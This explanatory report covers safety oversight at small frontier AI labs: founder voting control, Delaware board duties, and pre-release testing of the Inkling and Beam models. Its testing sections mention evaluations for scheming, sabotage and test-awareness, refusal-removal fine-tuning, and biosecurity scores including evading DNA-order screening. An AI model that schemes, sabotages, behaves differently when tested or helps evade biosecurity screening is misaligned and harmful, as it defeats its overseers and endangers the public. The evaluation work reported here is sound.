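# Safety oversight at small AI companies near the frontier that have no independent board

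## Small AI companies near the frontier

A small AI lab is a company with at most a few hundred staff that trains its own general-purpose models at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Several of these companies began when well-known researchers left OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Google DeepMind and raised very large sums before they had a product. In some of them the founders have founder control, meaning share or board voting rights that let one founder, or the founders together, win any vote. Such a company may also lack an independent director, a board member who is not a founder, employee or investor and has no major business tie to the company. The people who most want a model finished then also judge whether it is safe enough. Oversight depends on who besides the founders can learn of a danger, and who can stop a training run or a release.

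### Three companies and a Chinese comparison

Reflection AI is the oldest of the three Western labs. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind to found it in early 2024 and spent a year building coding agents in private. By October 2025 they had expanded their plans to include a strong American model with open weights. Releasing open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can undo the release. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter on the AI industry, lists $130 million from the first two funding rounds, $2 billion in October 2025 and a reported $2.5 billion in spring 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts the staff at around 230, up from roughly 60 in the autumn of 2025. Reflection published the weights of its first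 model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. It also offers approved commercial partners Laser, a tool that autonomously attacks a client's computer systems to find their weak points.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The Israeli business daily Globes (2026), in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, reported that by August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and had just over 50 employees, or about $140 million per employee. SSI had not yet shown the public a model. Outsiders had only rumour and the word of an investor, Gavin Baker, who said that a first model was days away. The technical description in Globes relies on unnamed experts and on a Toronto researcher's post about a company the post did not identify.

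Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team of about thirty. The company raised $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation, before it had released anything, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Its main product is Tinker, a service customers use to train existing models further. The company released its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026, Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Inkling 2 Mini later that month. Constantin (2026) described Mini, an open model that runs on a laptop, in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*.

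Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, is the comparable Chinese company. It develops the Kimi models, and its results are the best evidence of how close to the frontier a company outside the technology giants can get.

### How near they are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the most convenient measure, an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter of the score, and 60% of the weight now goes to tests with private questions or answers, so that developers cannot train on them. The leaders' scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Inkling models' scores come from its *Thinking Machines* page. The scores for Kimi and Beam come from FutureSearch, which took them from the live leaderboard on 26 November.

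| Developer | Model | Index score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | first place |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46–47 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 31 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Mini | 20 |
| Reflection | Beam | 18 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 13 |

Moonshot's best model scores about three quarters as high as GPT-6.2 Astra, Thinking Machines' best scores half as high, and Beam less than a third. These gaps depend a good deal on the choice of tests. Inkling scored 41 on the previous version of the index when it came out in July, and Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) ranked it by that score. Beam fell from 30 to 18 when the version changed. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight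 one was 3 points on the old index and 12 on the new, harder one.

An average score also hides how well a model performs at particular skills, including dangerous ones. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model that Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a computer's command line. It scored 34% on a sister test of scientific research tasks, where the leading model scored 63%. For someone worried about automated hacking, the command-line result matters more than the overall rank.

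A lab is frontier-leading if its models are among the best. FutureSearch (2026) uses a workable test: the lab must rank in the top five of the index or, if it releases nothing, there must be credible reports and at least one independent expert's judgement that it has trained a comparable model. None of the small labs in the table passes on its current score. A lab is frontier-capable if it has the people, money and chips to train a model that matches the leaders on some hard tasks, or one that would have led not long ago. Moonshot clearly qualifies. Thinking Machines has a fair claim after Inkling 2 Small, which more than doubled Inkling's score within four months. Reflection's claim rests more on its resources and the larger model it is already training than on Beam, and SSI's rests on its resources alone.

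FutureSearch does not expect Reflection or SSI to release a frontier model soon. Its median date is June 2034 for Reflection and about four years earlier for SSI. Its August forecast put Reflection's first flagship model in January 2027, and that model, Beam, came out in October 2026, at the early edge of the forecast range. Small labs need oversight before any of them takes first place, because a model some way behind the leaders may already be able to do serious harm.

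### Why a small team can get this far

Researchers take much of the know-how with them when they change companies. Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers and worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He later led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent, for Google's Gemini models. Laskin led the work there on reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Turing Post has no doubts about the founders' research ability, though its profile of Reflection is otherwise sceptical.

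AI labs can rent the chips they use to train and run models from compute providers, companies that rent out or supply such chips. Labs that rent on a large scale need investors more than staff. Reflection's lease with SpaceX costs roughly $150 million a month, up to a total of $6.3 billion through 2029, and its deal with Nebius is for more than $1 billion. Axios also mentions a reported multibillion-dollar cloud deal between Thinking Machines and Google.

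Labs also build on each other's published work and open models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers, in about 150 pages, the model's architecture, the filtering of its training data, the tuning of its learning rate and the software that keeps thousands of chips in use. The company did not release the full training data and pipeline, but a competent rival could still save months by using the report. In the final phase of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

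AI-written code is the newest part of the explanation, and the evidence from small labs is thin. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration of Tinker in which the company had Inkling write a training job for itself, run it and evaluate the result. The job had a toy goal, which was to produce a model that never uses the letter "e". Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) provides better evidence from a test on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run fast and that few engineers write well. Given ten hours, Inkling 2 Small solved on average 54 of 69 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 63. A team of fifty with access to such models has more engineering labour than its headcount suggests, though it is hard to tell from outside how much more.

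### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers use it to decide which developers their rules cover, and outsiders can often estimate it from two published numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments and other small pieces of data on which the model trains. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, 4 more. The word "active" matters because these models are mixtures of experts: they send each token through only a small part of the network, and the rest does no work on it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters in total but 41 billion active ones, and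 Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

For Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a third as much.

These figures cover only pretraining, the first long pass over the data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says this took four weeks for Beam on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip ran throughout and did useful work at only a tenth of its peak speed of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the total was about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This rough estimate is nearly double the pretraining figure, and the formula doesn't include any of that compute.

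Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Beam scores higher than Inkling on the current index despite a smaller pretraining run. Inkling 2 Small scores more than twice as high as Inkling, though with 17 billion active parameters it would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to match Inkling's pretraining compute.

### What a board does, and which decisions matter

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets, new shares and the largest contracts, and can request internal information. At a young company, the directors are usually founders and partners from the main investment funds, all of whom own stakes that a successful launch would make more valuable. An independent director has the same access but much less to gain or lose from the launch date. Such a director can ask for test results before a vote, press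 for an outside review and put an objection on record. Worried employees can also approach the director instead of their boss. If the founders can outvote everyone else, an independent director's power is mostly limited to obtaining information and objecting.

Even when a board has the votes to act, its decision may not last. In November 2023 Sutskever and three outside directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Globes credits the company's investors with his reinstatement.

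Four decisions carry most of the safety risk at a small lab. The first is whether to start a training run, which commits the money and creates the model's abilities. Outsiders seldom hear about this decision at the time. The second is whether to let staff use the new model on the company's own code and computers, where a model that misbehaves can do damage before it has any customers. The third is whether to release the model as a service, which the company can monitor and withdraw. The fourth is whether to publish the model's weights, which is the only one of these steps that the company can never reverse.

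The steps of a release can come close together or overlap. Thinking Machines put Inkling 2 Small on Tinker on 5 November without releasing its weights, which it planned to publish a week later if outside safety testing was complete. Before announcing the model, the company had let the public use early versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

Outsiders tend to get the documents they rely on late in this sequence. A model card, which describes a model and reports its tests, comes out with the release, after the first two decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It can apply earlier, but the company then has to follow it without anyone outside checking. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It works with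 whatever version the company provides, on the company's timetable.

### Four questions for every lever

A lever is a way for someone other than the founders to change what the company does. An investor may have a protective provision, which bars the company from certain acts unless a class of investors agrees. A compute provider can cut off access to chips, an insurer can refuse cover, and a regulator can fine the company. These levers may give outsiders less control in practice than on paper, and four questions help to find out how much they give.

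How well someone with power over a lab can oversee its safety depends on what they can see, when they find out, what they can stop, and whether they gain by stopping it. A company that rents chips to a lab may know how many are running and nothing about what the model on them can do. News of a dangerous ability is much less useful after the weights are public. The power to block the sale of a lab does not include the power to stop a training run. Nvidia put about $5 billion into SSI, and Globes expects that money to come back as orders for Nvidia's processors. An investor in that position has a good deal of influence over a lab and earns more the more the lab trains.

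## How founders control a company, and which legal duties remain

Most venture-backed American startups are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporation statute largely determines how much power a founder can keep. To win every vote, a founder needs a majority of the votes both on the board and among the stockholders who elect it. The terms investors saw for Thinking Machines in 2025 would provide both majorities.

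### How the votes add up

In spring 2025 The Information reported, citing documents sent to potential investors in Thinking Machines, that Mira Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors four, so she would win even if they all opposed her. Adding directors would not remove her majority, because her vote would grow with their number.

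This term protects a founder against the way founders usually lose control. Each large funding round tends to add an investor to the board, until the investors outnumber the founders. Greg Sands, a venture investor with 25 years' experience, told Garfinkle (2025) in an interview for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that he had never seen such a term until that spring, when he came across one in another deal.

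The founding team would also hold supervoting shares, meaning shares that carry more than one vote, with 100 votes each. Suppose the team owns a fraction f of the stock and everyone else has ordinary shares with one vote. The team has a majority when

100 × f > 1 − f

so f only has to exceed 1/101, or about 1%. A team that owned 20% of the stock would cast about 96% of the votes. With ten votes per share, a more common ratio, the threshold is about 9%.

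Section 212(a) of the Delaware Code gives each share one vote unless the certificate of incorporation (the charter) provides otherwise, and section 141(d) (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*) lets the charter give one director more votes than another. Such a term must be in the charter. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, as summarised by LexPlug, a Delaware judge struck down a bylaw that gave a company's chairman a tie-breaking vote, because the charter did not mention it. The law firm Mintz warned venture investors in *CAUTION* (2019) that a veto for one director in the financing documents may also count as unequal voting. Delaware sells copies of charters, so anyone can buy one and look for terms like Murati's.

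When directors have unequal votes, the statute defines a majority by votes rather than by number of directors. On a plain reading, a founder with five of nine votes is then a quorum alone, unless the charter or bylaws require more. Under section 141(k), founders who hold a majority of the stockholder votes can also usually remove a director without giving a reason. If one class of shares elected the director, though, only that class can do this. An investor's own director is therefore fairly safe from the founders, but they can usually remove an independent director elected by all the stockholders whenever they like.

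The other directors keep one modest protection, because a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents. A founder who wants to overrule them has to do it at a meeting, where they can ask questions and put their objections in the minutes.

The chief executive normally decides on training runs and releases, so many decisions that matter for safety never come to a board vote. A board that dislikes those decisions can refuse a budget or replace the chief executive. The Information reports that Murati could overrule the board on matters including the dismissal of executives, executive pay and offers to buy the company. Her extra votes would let her stop the other directors from refusing a budget or replacing the chief executive.

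### Whether the terms still hold

The 2025 documents described a funding round that was still open. Thinking Machines closed it that summer at a higher valuation and has not published the final terms. Garfinkle notes that later investors can insist on more ordinary terms if a company disappoints, but Thinking Machines seems to be in a strong negotiating position. In September 2026 it was in talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the new money at $5 billion to $6 billion. Murati may well keep her board vote after such a round, though no public source confirms this.

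The status of the supervoting shares is less settled because they belong to a team whose membership has changed. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Nikita Statsenko reported for the Russian business site RB.ru that a third of the staff had left by November. Whether the departing founders kept their 100-vote shares is not public. According to Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, Murati argued in June that the AI industry has too few structural checks, which is hard to reconcile with her holding a board vote that nobody can defeat.

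Even less is known about the other two labs, SSI and Reflection. Neither has disclosed how many votes its founders' shares carry, or whether any director is independent of founders and investors. They may not have copied Murati's terms, but founders who can raise billions before they have a product have the leverage to ask for similar ones.

### The duty of oversight

A director who can win every vote still owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Courts apply these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no personal conflict, unless they acted in bad faith or irrationally. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses this rule to show that directors who delay a product for safety have little to fear from impatient investors. The rule also protects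 directors who release a product too early.

Delaware law is stricter when a controlling stockholder does business with the company, for example by selling it another firm that the stockholder owns. Such a deal is safe from a lawsuit only if disinterested directors or stockholders approve it, or if it is fair. These rules do not apply when a founder has the company publish a risky model, because the founder is not making a deal with the company.

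The duty most relevant to safety comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they must not ignore those alerts. A plaintiff has to show that the directors made no such effort or knowingly ignored the alerts. Carelessness is not enough, and for two decades almost all such claims failed at the first stage.

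*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived the duty. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people and had to recall all its products. A stockholder obtained the board's records and found that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

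A small lab whose main product is a powerful model is in a similar position. If its board never discussed tests for dangerous abilities, a stockholder could argue that the board had no system for monitoring the lab's most important risk. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, so a founder who is chief executive would owe it in that role too.

The duty of oversight requires rather little, however. A board that receives a safety report every quarter has a reporting system, even if it draws poor conclusions from the reports. Oversight claims are also most likely to succeed when the company broke a law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed such claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not a failure of oversight. If no statute forbids a release, a court might well treat it as a business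 risk too.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

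Under section 365(b), the balancing requirement expressly creates no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the benefit. Directors satisfy the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock does not by itself make a director interested, so a founder with billions at stake in a launch can still count as disinterested. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

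Stockholders in a private company can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. At a valuation of $40 billion, that stake is worth roughly $800 million. Most holders of such stakes are founders and large investors, who would profit from the release. Weiss reports that nobody is known to have brought such a suit in Delaware.

Founders with a majority of the votes can also give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only an ordinary majority vote to convert to a standard corporation. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported more than a year later.

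### Why lawsuits come too late

Only stockholders can normally enforce the duty of oversight. They sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Someone harmed by a model may have other claims, but cannot use the directors' duties to stop the next release.

Venture funds are the stockholders best placed to sue, but they rarely do. Weiss explains that a fund known for suing founders would lose access to future deals, and that investors hesitate to criticise founders even in board meetings. Small stockholders have little say over their own legal rights. When Fox and Snap changed their charters to shield officers from some damages claims, holders of non-voting shares argued that the change needed a separate vote of their class. The Court of Chancery ruled against them, according to an opinion from Delaware Courts, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2024.

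A more serious problem is that a lawsuit can take too long to prevent harm. The Blue Bell outbreak was in 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019 and the parties settled in 2020. A court can order a company to delay a release, but a stockholder would first need to know about the plan and have evidence of bad faith. If the company publishes the model's weights first, the case is moot. The threat of a lawsuit may still lead directors to ask for test results and keep better minutes, which is probably the main use of these duties at a small lab.

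### How boards usually change

Murati's terms interrupt the well-documented shift of control from founders to investors. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko followed the boards of several thousand venture-backed American startups. Founders typically control the board at the start. After the second round of funding, founders and investors share control, and an independent director often holds the deciding vote. Investors take over later. While control is shared, the independent director mainly settles disputes between people who all want the company to grow more valuable. Weiss adds that such directors owe their seats to the founders and investors, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to protect the public.

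Noam Wasserman's *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2017) used data on 6,130 American startups to examine how founders' control is related to company value. It looked at whether founders were still chief executive and whether they controlled the board. Investors valued a company 17% to 22% lower, on average, for each of these positions the founders kept. The causation could run in either direction, since founders of weaker companies may have trouble attracting the investors and managers who would take control from them.

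Among listed companies, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that firms with supervoting shares start out with a higher valuation than similar firms without them, but the advantage disappears six to nine years after listing. This may be because a founder's vision adds the most value early on and entrenched control reduces value more as time passes. All these studies measure company structure or value. A lab could make its investors rich and still release something dangerous, so the results provide little direct evidence about safety.

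### Theranos and FTX

Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, had a distinguished board that could not overrule its founder, Elizabeth Holmes. The directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the former defence secretary William Perry. Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each, the same number as in the terms for Thinking Machines. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), this gave her more than 99% of the votes.

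They also lacked the information and expertise to challenge her. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz sided with Holmes. The problems came out because employees spoke to regulators and to Carreyrou, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Holmes kept her voting control until 2018, when a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission required her to give it up.

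In 2008, before Holmes had the supervoting shares, the board decided to replace her as chief executive after two managers warned that her sales forecasts were unrealistic. The directors had the votes to remove her, but she talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX did not even have a board of that kind. Investors put about $1.8 billion into it without taking a board seat. When it collapsed in November 2022, around $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Much of it had gone to a trading firm that the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, mostly owned. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to handle the bankruptcy, told the court that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. An independent director could at least have asked where the customers' money was.

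The two frauds show how long a founder with full control can hide a serious problem from investors who have put in hundreds of millions of dollars. They do not show that founder control produces fraud, since Google and Meta have also had founders with supervoting shares for years. Both frauds involved deliberate deception. If a lab honestly misjudged its model, a director would find it easier to question, but the mistake might be harder for anyone outside to notice.

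### Would an independent board have stopped them?

The best-known test of an independent board at an AI company came in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been consistently candid with its members. A nonprofit controlled the business, and most of the nonprofit's directors owned no equity in it.

According to Weiss, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft, which supplied the company with money and computing power, announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. After five days the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted to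 remove him lost their seats.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that product safety concerns had not caused it. Nobody tested whether the directors could have delayed a model, and they may not have known when to try. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

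Two founders of today's small labs were directly involved in these events. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the employees' letter. Murati served as interim chief executive for two days. Their experience may help explain why each later wanted a company that outsiders could not easily disrupt.

Anthropic chose a slower and more elaborate design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. It also has protective provisions over some actions that could significantly alter the company. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which Weiss calls a constraint on the trust's independence.

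Weiss doubts that such structures protect the public, mainly because investors can use their bargaining power against the board. In one example, a board that cares only about society's welfare has a product worth 5 units to society, and a safety feature would raise its value to 15. The company's only investor threatens to withdraw, which would close the company, unless the board releases the product immediately. The board must choose between 5 and nothing, so it releases the product without the feature, and society loses the extra 10. If the product is worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the board lets the company close, and society loses the 5 it could have had. The threat changes nothing only if the product would be harmful even with the feature. In the first two cases, society loses even though the directors are honest and hold all the votes.

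Weiss makes two further objections. Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but also be less able to recognise a technical risk, so they may stop the wrong things. Unusual structures can frighten off investors and staff. In a shorter version for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he suggests that these structures may be better understood as public relations.

*Not for Private Gain*, a public letter signed in April 2025 by AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates, opposed OpenAI's restructuring and asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep the nonprofit in control. It argued that someone must be able to dismiss the executives and that a public official should be able to enforce the mission. OpenAI revised its plan, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors. Under the terms that the two attorneys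 general accepted, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. With that power, the 2023 board could have stopped a release without dismissing anyone.

Weiss's objection about cost is weakest for the companies this report covers. He accepts that founders with rare reputations can impose unusual terms. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round, when the median for that stage was $11 million. Thinking Machines and SSI raised far more than that before releasing a model of their own. Investors who accept that a founder can outvote everyone else would probably accept a safety committee with a narrow veto. As Weiss points out, Delaware law allows an ordinary company to establish such a committee in its charter, so its absence is largely the founders' choice.

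His argument about bargaining power is harder to answer, and it may apply even more strongly to a small lab. A company with fifty or two hundred staff depends on a few researchers who could leave together and on whoever supplies its chips. If the board dismissed the founder, the company might be left with little more than a lease and its model weights. Independent directors would therefore probably achieve more by seeing test results early and blocking a specific release than by threatening to remove the founder.

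### The case for founder control

Founders argue that their control protects safety from commercial pressure. SSI says its business model leaves safety, security and progress "all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors who can dismiss a chief executive for delaying a launch will probably get their launch. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can wait. That founder can also turn down a buyer with lower safety standards, and Sutskever rejected an approach from Meta in 2025.

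The OpenAI episode supports this point, since directors there had formal control but lost to funders and staff. Votes only partly protect a founder's control. A founder with 96% of the votes who will run out of cash in six months still has to listen to investors. SSI's $7 billion and small staff probably protect it better than any charter could. Justin Stevens, an investor whom Garfinkle interviewed, said that special voting terms sometimes just formalize the control a founder already has.

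The main weakness of the argument is that founder control protects the founder's judgement whether it is good or bad. SSI promised at its founding that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Two years later, an investor expected a model within days. There may be good reasons for the change, but no one outside the company had a way to examine them or object. A founder could stay free from commercial pressure and still give an independent director the right to see test results, or name a person who decides on releases.

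### What a stock-exchange listing changes

Going public takes away some of this freedom, and how much depends on the exchange. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees at the time, so it counts as a small lab.

Hong Kong requires every listed company to have at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. A listed company's supervoting shares can carry at most ten votes each, and only one when stockholders appoint or remove an independent director or amend the company's constitution. Founders can still win most decisions, but they cannot use their extra votes to remove an independent director who challenges them. Murati's reported 100-vote shares would exceed the ten-vote limit.

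They would be acceptable in New York, where Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange set no such cap for a newly listed company. Both exchanges also exempt a company from the usual requirement that most directors be independent if one person or group holds more than half the votes. The company still needs an audit committee of independent directors, but that committee's main job is to oversee the accounts.

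A listed company must also publish its voting structure, the names of its directors and the risks it knows to be material to investors. That alone would be a large change for SSI or Reflection. But the exchanges do not require tests for dangerous abilities, and investors consider a risk material if it could move the share price. A model's ability to help strangers attack a hospital's computers might count as a material risk, but quite possibly only after someone had used the model that way.

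## What small labs did before releasing their models

Thinking Machines and Reflection are private companies, so even the stock exchanges' disclosure rules do not bind them. Both still tested their models before release. They and Moonshot released six models between July and November 2026. Outsiders can check some of the companies' accounts of their testing much better than others, and in most cases only the company judged whether its model was safe enough.

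### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines announced Inkling and published its weights on 15 July 2026. Axios reported that the company also previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, and planned to release its weights after testing. It released them on 30 July with *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Inkling-Small matches or beats Inkling on many reasoning and coding tests, though it has 12 billion active parameters and Inkling has 41 billion.

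Thinking Machines gave the fullest account of its safety work in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay it published after releasing both models. Company staff ran three sets of tests. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including harmful tasks that require the model to operate tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models on all three sets.

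Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general violations of Thinking Machines' rules. Handshake AI studied conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities relevant to weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company did not say how long each organisation had, or which version it tested.

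Refusals give little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might, and ran them through the weapons and hacking tests. The altered versions offered no new help compared with other open models. This was probably the most useful of the company's tests, since it examined a model that a malicious user could have. It may still understate the worst case, because the training, as described, taught the models to comply with requests, whereas an attacker with enough data could also teach them skills they lacked on release.

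The company's model cards include scores on two public tests. FORTRESS separately measures how well a model withholds dangerous help from people who try to trick it and whether it still answers harmless questions that look similar. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists forbidden requests. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
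|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Inkling does well on these tests for an open model. Inkling-Small is newer and better at coding, but it scores 6.4 points lower on adversarial prompts. StrongREJECT scores barely differ between these models. The three columns provide little evidence about what happens after someone removes the refusals.

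Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports results for 21 tests of ability and three of safety, but none for weapons or hacking. On those subjects, it briefly describes the methods and concludes that Inkling brings no "material uplift" beyond what open models already offer. The safety text in the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is almost identical, apart from the model's name. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who otherwise liked Inkling's release, remarked a day later that its card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

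In both cards, the company acknowledges that the models sometimes comply with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly, and it recommends that businesses add a separate filter. Businesses that want to protect their customers can do this, but someone who downloads the weights to cause harm will not add a filter.

It is also unclear whether the outside testers saw the final version of Inkling-Small. After making the preview version, Thinking Machines continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks, and it released the finished model 15 days after announcing the preview. If the extra training took up most of those 15 days, little time was left to test the final version. The company might have made the preview well before announcing it, which could have left more time for testing.

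Nobody can take either model back, because the Apache 2.0 licence permits anyone to copy and redistribute the weights. Someone unconnected with Thinking Machines has already put a copy of Inkling on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a tester found a serious danger, the company could do little more than delete its own copy and warn people.

### Beam

Reflection published far more about Beam. Its Open Safety Framework covers four categories of serious risk: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company rates Beam "Limited" in all four. It defines this as no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material growth in threats relative to comparable open models. The report dates from November, some weeks after Reflection released the weights on 16 October, though the company may have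 published some of the results earlier.

For biology, Reflection ran Beam and twelve other open models on tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The four knowledge tests have human reference scores, which are either the experts' average or a score that SecureBio says is above that average. The other two tests, in which the model works as an agent with software tools, have no human scores.

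| Test | Human experts | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 3rd, tied | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) |
| Designing DNA fragments | none | 82.1% | 11th | 100% (three models) |
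| Evading the screening of DNA orders | none | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% (Kimi K3) |

Beam's rank rises as the questions get closer to dangerous pathogens, and it comes first on the most sensitive ones, but only narrowly. Reflection put 100 questions to each model three times, and Beam got one more answer right out of 300 than GLM-5.2. Beam did much worse on the two agent tasks, which are closer to what someone planning an attack would need. Beam is unremarkable among the 13 models tested, but they all know a good deal about this subject. Even the lowest scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, well above the human reference.

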